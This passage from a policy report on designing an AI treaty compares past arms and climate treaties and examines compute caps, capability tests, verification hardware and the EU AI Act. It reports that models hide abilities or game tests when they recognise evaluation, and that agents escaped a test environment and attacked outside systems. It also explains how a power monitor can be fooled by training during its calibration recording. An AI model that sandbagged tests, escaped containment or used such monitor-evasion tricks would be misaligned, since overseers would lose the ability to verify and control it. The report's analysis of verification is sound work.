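*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to the lists on 16 October 2018, and Russia submitted its own proposals six weeks later. In January 2019 the Council supported the joint proposal. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the requirements. On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected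 to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the Conference.

Russia had no veto in the Conference, because Article VIII of the convention allows a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if members cannot reach consensus. Russia modified its proposal, and in November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its own list.

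The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW (2020), the organisation that carries out the convention. (Kelle gives 20 June, but 7 June is exactly 180 days after the notice.) The whole process took 600 days. Under the simplified procedure, one state could delay the change but not stop it. Without objections, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier than it did.

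The new lists soon proved incomplete. The nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the lists. Using it was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. The lists only determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

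An AI agreement could likewise combine a general ban on certain dangerous systems with a list of training methods or test results that trigger an inspection. A developer who used an unlisted method might avoid the routine inspection but would still have to obey the ban. But the parties would need a way to settle disputes about what the ban covered, and the Salisbury case shows that they may not even agree on who broke it.

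### Deadlock in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has an equally broad ban but no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and secretly kept a very large weapons programme, and Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission of the violation. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the specialist news service CBW Events argues that the convention still played a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading widely. That is plausible but hard to test, because without inspections nobody knows how many states comply, and armed forces may have had their own reasons to avoid weapons that are difficult to control.

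In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits by inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group could act only by consensus (CBW Events, 2025), so the talks stopped. A protocol without the United States would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry, but the other states could at least have built a working inspection system that the United States could join later.

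The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on ways to strengthen the convention. This group also decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected to parts of its work. At the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, delegates could not agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025).

By late August 2026, after fifty-five days of substantive talks, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group had agreed, at least informally, to 93.5% of its draft report. A deal was further off than this figure suggests, because no part of the text is final until the parties accept all of it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a new body to review scientific developments. States still disagreed strongly about when they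 could refuse to export biological materials and technology. They also disagreed about whether new bodies would have to work by consensus.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, set the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process could implode without an agreement. Even a successful session would create advisory bodies and further talks on verification rather than an inspectorate. If the 2027 review conference did not put the decisions into effect directly, they could have to wait for the next one in 2032.

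Meanwhile, the danger is growing. The working group's chair opened the August session by noting reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. An AI agreement that banned dangerous systems but left inspections to a later consensus could likewise go decades without them.

### From binding climate targets to national pledges

Climate negotiators have tried several ways of turning a broad aim into specific duties. The 1992 framework convention gave developed countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012, but none for developing countries, including China and India. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2012. Global emissions kept rising even though most of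 the countries that remained bound by their targets met them, some easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after communism ended.

Renewing the targets was slow. In December 2012 the parties adopted an amendment that set new targets for 2013–2020. It needed formal acceptance by three-quarters of the parties and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

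Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party instead chooses its own target. It must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. Between rounds, the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, first completed in 2023. Parties have no legal duty to achieve their pledges, which made the agreement easy to join. It entered into force in less than a year, while Kyoto had taken more than seven.

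Governments have followed the cycle late and unevenly. New pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September, according to Finke. Many more did so around the climate conference that November. The pledges have become stronger, at least on paper. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that meeting them in full would limit warming this century to 2.3–2.5°C, while existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C. When governments adopted the agreement, projected warming was 3–3.5°C.

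The world was still emitting more greenhouse gas in 2024 than in 2015. This resembles the pledge-and-review experiment, in which students' pledges rose more than their contributions. It is also unclear how much of the improved outlook is due to the Paris Agreement, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same decade.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Under Article 28, a state must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it before giving notice, and withdrawal takes another year. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017 but could not give formal notice until November 2019. (Finke dates the notice to shortly after the agreement entered into force, which Article 28 would have prohibited.) The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and President Biden brought the country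 back 107 days later.

In January 2025, Trump gave notice for the second time that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and it was out within a year. In January 2026, he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. The long wait before the first Paris withdrawal had given voters a chance to reverse the decision before it did much damage, but the second wait was much shorter. Negotiators of an AI agreement could impose a new waiting period on any state that rejoins and then wants to withdraw again.

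### Three arms treaties that ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five tons that Britain or the United States had. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, so the countries competed in building those instead. Three of the five capped cruisers in another treaty in 1930. An AI training cap that left out research on algorithms, as Finke's does, could similarly shift competition to that research.

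Under Article XXIII, any party could end the Washington treaty by giving two years' notice, but the treaty would last until at least the end of 1936. Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended for all five powers on 31 December 1936. The notice came less than thirteen years after the signing, although Finke places it at the end of a 24-year period.

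Finke cites this treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outsider can catch up. But the treaty did allow withdrawal, so its text supports only a narrower rule, an initial period in which nobody may leave. Japan stayed until the end of that period and left at the earliest date the treaty allowed. Its notice ended the treaty for everyone, so the other four parties could not keep the limits among themselves without a new agreement.

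The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to launch a nuclear attack and then block the retaliation. By the late 1990s the United States wanted a defence against smaller countries such as North Korea. President Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended in June 2002. According to Finke, Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states and the changes since the Soviet collapse.

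The United States needed Russia's consent to change the treaty but not to leave it. If Russia refused to allow a limited missile defence, it therefore risked losing every limit in the treaty. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another nuclear arms agreement, which had never entered into force. An AI treaty that was much harder to amend than to leave could end the same way, even if most parties would have preferred to revise it.

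New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect on 5 February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Article XIV gave it a ten-year term and allowed an extension of at most five years. The two governments extended it on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits until 2026, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did the same. The two governments had not signed a replacement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The limits had outlasted the inspections by almost six years, during which each government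 relied mainly on its own intelligence to check them. Satellite images can show many of the weapons, but not an AI training run.

### What happened when governments did nothing

If governments failed to act, a new rule took effect under some of these treaties, while under others the old rule stayed in force or the treaty ended.

| Decision | Result if governments did nothing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
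| Changes to SOLAS adopted 1966–1973 | Old rules stay | None took effect |
| Most technical changes to SOLAS since 1974 | New rules take effect | Usually in force within 18–24 months |
| Joint proposal on Novichok agents, 2019 | New list takes effect | Russia objected, then agreed to a deal |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | No inspections | The United States refused and the talks stopped |
| Kyoto targets for 2013–2020 | No new binding targets | In force on the last day of the period |
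| Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | Treaty continues | Japan ended it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001 | Treaty continues | The United States ended it |
| New START, 2026 | Treaty expires | It expired |

Procedure made the biggest difference when governments were slow rather than opposed. Shipping is the best evidence, because amendments to the same convention stalled when they needed explicit acceptance but took effect under tacit acceptance. The Kyoto amendment was also delayed because it needed acceptance from many developing countries that had no targets and little reason to hurry. Tacit acceptance would probably have brought it into force years earlier, but would not have brought in the United States or persuaded Japan and Russia to take on the new targets they had refused. The ozone treaties' binding adjustments have mostly avoided such delays, but their parties have also usually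 agreed on the changes.

A good procedure helped against a determined opponent only when the other countries could proceed without that opponent's consent and the opponent had something to gain from a deal. In 2019 Russia faced a possible two-thirds vote and wanted chemicals it had proposed added to the chemical weapons treaty's list. It also gave up little by accepting the other new listings, since it denied having Novichoks. In 2001 the United States could stop the biological weapons talks by refusing its consent, and it saw the proposed inspections as a danger.

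A better amendment rule would not have saved the Washington treaty, because Japan wanted equality and the other powers would not accept it. A compromise on missile defence might have saved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for a time, but only if Russia had seen a limited American system as less dangerous than an unlimited one. Both treaties ended because of political interests, and their withdrawal clauses determined only the timing.

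In an AI agreement, tacit acceptance would suit changes that most governments would ignore, such as a new way to count computation on an unfamiliar type of chip. It would do little to help lower a cap on training, because the United States and China would notice and could object before the deadline.

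## Technical studies: keeping limits measurable and compliance checkable

Even if the United States and China both kept to a cap on training compute, improved training methods would allow more capable AI to be trained under it over time. The parties would need to measure how quickly this was happening and check that nobody was secretly training above the cap.

### How fast a compute cap loosens

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap allows abilities that would have needed *g*^*t* times the cap at signing. At the three-fold annual rate cited in the MIRI draft, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would after three years allow abilities that once needed 27 times that much computation. At a six-fold rate, the factor would be 216.

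| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the cap is ten times too loose | Original computation matched by a 10^24 FLOP run after three years | Cap that would hold ability constant after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 8 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |

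Nobody knows which row is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between about three-fold and four-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at six-fold. Most of them work at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. They used 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, and assumed that

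ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability increases with a proportional increase in compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

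Only three model families had enough data to estimate *k*, and the estimates ranged from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. After three years, the cap could therefore be anywhere from as strict as on the day of signing to 125,000 times looser. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones, they estimated a nine-fold fall each year, with a range of 3 to 40.

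MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published the same month, looks at how quickly developers can match an ability someone else has already reached. Despite the title, its author expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

All these rates come from years when developers could train and publish freely. A cap and a ban on some research would probably slow the improvement, although companies that could not improve their models by using more chips would also try harder to find better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains might come from better data. If so, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but not work on data would leave much of the improvement unrestricted.

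The parties could lower the cap on a schedule, but smaller runs are harder to find. At the six-fold rate, the cap would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP within three years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could finish a run of that size in about three days.

### Computation outside the training run

A cap on training compute also misses the compute a model uses when it runs. Many models now reason before answering, and they often do better when they reason for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could undermine rules based on training compute. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how a developer could train a model below a threshold and then make up the difference by using more compute when the model runs.

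Letting a model generate more text when it answers seems to weaken a cap on training compute without making the cap useless. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on a set of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute could match a larger one, but it needed about 14 times as many tokens (fragments of words), 1.6 million compared with 111,300. The post gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times, so the figure is only approximate.

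Past a certain point, extra reasoning also stops improving a model's score. Ruiloba Portilla found this plateau in every period examined. Larger models tended to gain more from each extra token on harder tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because the abilities that worry governments mostly involve long and difficult work.

Using existing models to write training data for new ones may be a bigger loophole. A developer could spend 10^25 FLOP having a model produce worked solutions to hard problems, then train a new model on the best of them with less than 10^24. The cost of producing such data is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. The parties could count the computation used to generate data towards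 the cap, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from ordinary use of the model.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids some of these problems. For example, a rule could apply to any model able to break into well-defended computer networks, however much computation had gone into it. But the parties could enforce that rule only if they had a reliable test of this ability.

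Most tests do not stay informative for long. Ho and colleagues note that recent benchmarks tend to reach saturation, where the best models score close to the maximum, within one to two years and often within months. Their statistical model shows why. It treats a model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test and *α* is how sharply scores rise with ability. They found that the ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. With an invented *α* of 4, a test on which the best model scores 50% today would have given the best model of a year ago 10%. It would give next year's best model 90% and the following year's 99%. After that, the test could hardly distinguish a modest improvement from a huge one.

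Tests are proxies for dangers that nobody can safely reproduce. Saturation would matter less if a test measured exactly what the treaty prohibited, because any model with a high enough score would exceed the treaty's limit. Ho and colleagues add that many benchmarks are unrealistic, some contain a lot of errors, and scores often depend on the instructions, tools and computation that testers give the model.

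A low score may therefore mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code. It was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once somebody has found such a combination, others can copy it easily. Governments could also combine a model with classified data or equipment that no tester had.

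Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest asking what somebody with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. A treaty could, for example, set limits on what ten skilled engineers could get a model to do in three months with $1 million of computation. Testers can answer that question, although a state could easily spend more.

The model itself may also distort the result. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit unintended ways of scoring well, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. A model that could recognise a test might behave more cautiously during it than in ordinary use, or conceal an ability. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by closely copying real working conditions, but they could not be sure that a good result was genuine.

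Neither kind of threshold is reliable enough to use alone. This supports Scholefield and colleagues' proposal of using a compute threshold to decide which models to test.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) review ways to detect violations by a determined government. The table's time estimates for the first four methods come from Scher and Thiergart. The estimate for network taps comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and covers only a demonstration device.

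| Method | What it can detect | Available today? | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Chips that have gone missing | Not as an international system | Under a year |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips that enter or leave declared sites | Yes, if states grant access | None |
| Secure features in new chips | A chip's location and, in some designs, its work | Only in forms that a state could probably defeat | At least two years |
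| Secure devices added to existing chips | A chip's location, or work that differs from what the operator declared | No | One to two years, plus about a year to produce and install |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | As pilots | A few months for a small team |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret sites and false declarations | Yes | Little preparation |

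Keeping a register of new chips would be fairly easy, because fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced ones. Finding the millions already in use would be much harder. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has a tool that checks the location of more than 100,000 of its chips, and that in December 2026 it announced that many foreign cloud companies would have to install it. This shows that companies can track chips on a large scale, but China would probably not accept the tool as neutral, because it belongs to an American company and supports American export controls.

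Inspectors who count chips still cannot see what the chips are computing. A fairly simple remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

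Another approach is to repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme for doing this in a data centre that both sides have verified. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes that each side use computers it trusts and compare the results, so that they would not need to build a shared facility first.

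Even very good records leave room for cheating. If a state has 10,000 H100s and can prove what they were doing for 99% of the year, the other 1% still gives it more than three and a half days' use of all the chips, enough for about three secret runs at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. For a run ten times that size, the state would have to combine the hidden time from about three years, so the records would still prevent the largest violations. But if the parties lowered the cap 216-fold to keep up with better training methods, a run at the new cap would take less than eight minutes.

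Human sources could reveal what the equipment misses, because a large secret project needs many skilled people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A government that punishes disclosure severely would be harder to monitor in this way.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. David, who says he is not an expert, thinks a pause agreed then would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the centres to reopen for permitted work. Investing in verification would therefore make an agreement cheaper to maintain and harder to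 violate.

### A working monitor and its weak point

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor on one Nvidia H200 chip, using a sensor clamped around a power cable to measure the current the chip drew. The monitor learned the current patterns of permitted activity, such as answering requests or standing idle, and needed no examples of cheating. It raised an alarm when the current did not match those patterns.

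Kimpson then alternated short bursts of training with permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that could be scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites, detectors that had learned from examples of training identified it with 97% and 98% accuracy. Detection fell to about half or less when training was disguised in some ways the detectors had not seen, although a second test in one of the studies restored it to at least 98%.

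The monitor is calibrated on a recording of normal work, so an operator who secretly trains a model during that recording can cause it to miss later training. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed all of one kind of disguised training, in which training and permitted work shared the chip. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

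The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor. A large data centre would also produce many more false alarms. If every chip produced one in 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, too many for anyone to investigate individually. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the real rate, and combining signals from many chips might lower it.

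Larger trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and will publish both its failures and its successes. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, gives no results for either trial.

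### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case usually concerns a particular system, but a case for raising a cap would have to cover models that nobody had trained yet, including models from developers less careful than the one that wrote the case.

Suppose the parties are considering tripling the cap and would not review it again for a year. If the computation needed for a given ability fell six-fold in that time, developers could end the year training models as capable as those that would have needed 18 times the old cap at the start. The safety case would have to show that models up to that level were acceptable, even after users had given them better tools and let them reason for longer.

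It could argue that the new models would still lack dangerous abilities, but that would require tests that could predict the models' abilities. It could instead argue that safeguards would prevent harm. Scher and Thiergart note that the parties would then need to monitor every running copy of a model, and suggest keeping its weights (the numbers that training produces) inside secure data centres. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

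Developers could instead try to show that the models would not try to cause harm. The evidence for this is weakest, because nobody can be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training. The mathematical proofs that Finke considers would be more convincing, because a rival government could check them without trusting the developer. But under the Tegmark and Omohundro proposal he cites, researchers would first have to extract the algorithms a model has learned, and governments would have to agree on a mathematical definition of "safe".

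No agreed standard exists for judging such a case. Scher and Thiergart built their study around compute thresholds partly because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood to rely on safety cases. Even with the same evidence, one government might raise the cap if experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, while another might insist on one in a million, and no current test could tell those two levels of risk apart.

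To reduce guesswork, the parties could allow one supervised training run above the cap and test the model before deciding whether to raise the cap for everyone. They would need to know that the developer later used the same model they had tested. Some chips can already run code in a sealed environment that would let both sides confirm this without revealing secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state.

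### What the technical body would need

The treaty's technical body would need better data than outside researchers have. Ho and colleagues could not estimate the rate of progress precisely because so few developers had published comparable models. The body could require each major developer to train several small models of different sizes every year, using its latest methods. It could then measure the improvement directly. Developers would have a reason to use worse methods in these runs to keep the cap high, so inspectors would need to compare the runs with the company's normal work.

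The staff would have to include chip engineers and AI researchers who could design checks as well as carry them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that engineers have barely examined most of the hardware methods that policy proposals rely on. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips themselves.

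The body would also need the power to update definitions and adjust the cap within agreed bounds. At the six-fold rate, a cap becomes twice as loose in under five months, so an annual decision would be too slow to hold AI ability steady. But reacting to every sign of faster progress would cause mistakes. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could often detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but their method also showed an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. The body could let small, scheduled reductions take effect automatically and require a second kind of evidence for larger ones.

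Finally, the treaty should specify what happens when a measurement fails. When the best models score above 90% on a test, the body could have three months to replace it, with the existing limits staying in force until it did. Inspectors could regularly run disguised training to check whether the monitors detected it. If a monitor failed, the body could count the missing hours as though the chips had been training at full speed. A day without data from 10,000 H100s would then count as almost a full run at the cap, giving the operator a strong reason to keep the monitors working. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could also make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so the other parties could respond without proof of what the state was hiding.

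## AI laws and company policies in force: how they have been revised

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, adjust a compute threshold without new legislation. An AI treaty might give an official body a similar power. The Commission does not appear to have used its power, although governments and experts have urged it to. Meanwhile, EU lawmakers rewrote other parts of the Act in about eight months, and OpenAI halted much of its work within days of an incident.

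### The EU threshold that has not moved

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models' abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Because the threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, setting it at the wrong level does less damage than it would in a treaty that capped training.

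Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a measure it writes itself under powers granted by a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the amendment takes effect, as under tacit acceptance in shipping.

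France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their companies, and the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, and tens of models were about to exceed the existing threshold, which dated from 2023 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

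The threshold is hard to revise, partly because having more models above it is a reason to raise it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it. A Commission spokesman told Out-Law that many models probably exceed the threshold already, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less computation. The Commission can partly avoid this choice, because Article 51 also lets it designate an individual model below the threshold. An AI treaty could combine a numerical threshold with a similar power, though the United States and China would probably both want a veto over any designation.

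Under Article 90, a scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force. The panel's main contribution so far is a set of questions for companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It does not seem to have issued an alert.

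Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with more detailed guidance, which the EU published in July 2025. According to Arab48, its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The code can change faster than the Act because new testing methods could be added without a vote in Parliament, but nobody appears to have revised it yet. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. If the code became much stricter, more companies might refuse to sign or withdraw, although they would still have to obey the Act.

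Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. The Commission can respond to dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, but developers cannot be sure what the category will cover next year. A company must accept that uncertainty to sell in Europe, whereas a major power could refuse to sign a treaty whose future duties it could not predict.

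### A deadline that forced a revision

Lawmakers were much faster to revise the Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as software that helps employers choose staff or helps banks assess borrowers. Many of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the resulting law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery now begin on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the changes. Lawmakers had set a date for the duties before the things companies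 needed to comply were ready. The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for moving chips could have the same problem.

The same law added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company breaks the bans if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers justified the bans by pointing to the spread of "nudification" apps since they wrote the original Act.

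The Omnibus also gave the Commission a new power to limit duties in the AI Act that overlap with product safety law, where that law already gives equal or better protection. The amended text of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to specify these cases by 2 August 2027 without reducing the overall level of protection. An AI agreement could loosen limits on the same principle. For example, the parties might let a technical body drop an inspection only after another method had proved at least as good at finding violations.

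The difference in deadlines probably helps explain why the EU used its slow procedure before its fast one. If lawmakers had not acted, companies would have faced duties on high-risk AI in August without the standards they needed, whereas the compute threshold would just have stayed the same without action from the Commission. A treaty that lets a technical body adjust a cap should therefore also set dates by which the body must change the cap or publish its reasons for keeping it.

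### The first enforcement actions

The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty companies received them, including Chinese ones.

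In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The Commission questioned both companies in the autumn and sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Many proposals for a first agreement include a duty to report incidents, but developers could not report incidents they had not noticed.

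It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the exemption applies, but that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the official's reading prevails, the Act will cover more than many companies expected without being amended. EU courts can settle such a dispute, but the United States and China could each keep their own reading of a treaty if they had not accepted a court to interpret it.

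| Power under the AI Act | Who holds it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Apparently none |
| Issue an alert about a model | Scientific panel | Apparently none |
| Request information | Commission | Since August 2026 |
| Fine a developer or restrict a model | Commission | None |
| Amend the Act itself | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | July 2026 |

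Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. That could increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If enforcement causes this much friction between allies, an international inspectorate that penalised a Chinese or American company could cause far more.

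### American states copy and extend each other's laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a state law. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the two laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical. Developers must publish a safety framework, issue reports on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

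Illinois added a stronger check by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year from 2028. The Illinois law gives modest support to starting with easy duties, since the state could copy rules that companies already knew and concentrate on adding the audits. But the audits are still more than a year away, and neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

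All three states wrote their definitions into statute, so changing a core definition would normally take another law. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but leaves the decision to the legislature. If one state changed its definition, the three laws would differ until the others made the same change. Countries that copied each other's AI rules without a shared body to update them would have the same problem.

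Companies can revise their own safety frameworks much more easily, so the Illinois law makes those revisions public. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days. A company that weakened its policy would have to explain why, but this requirement wouldn't prevent it from making the change.

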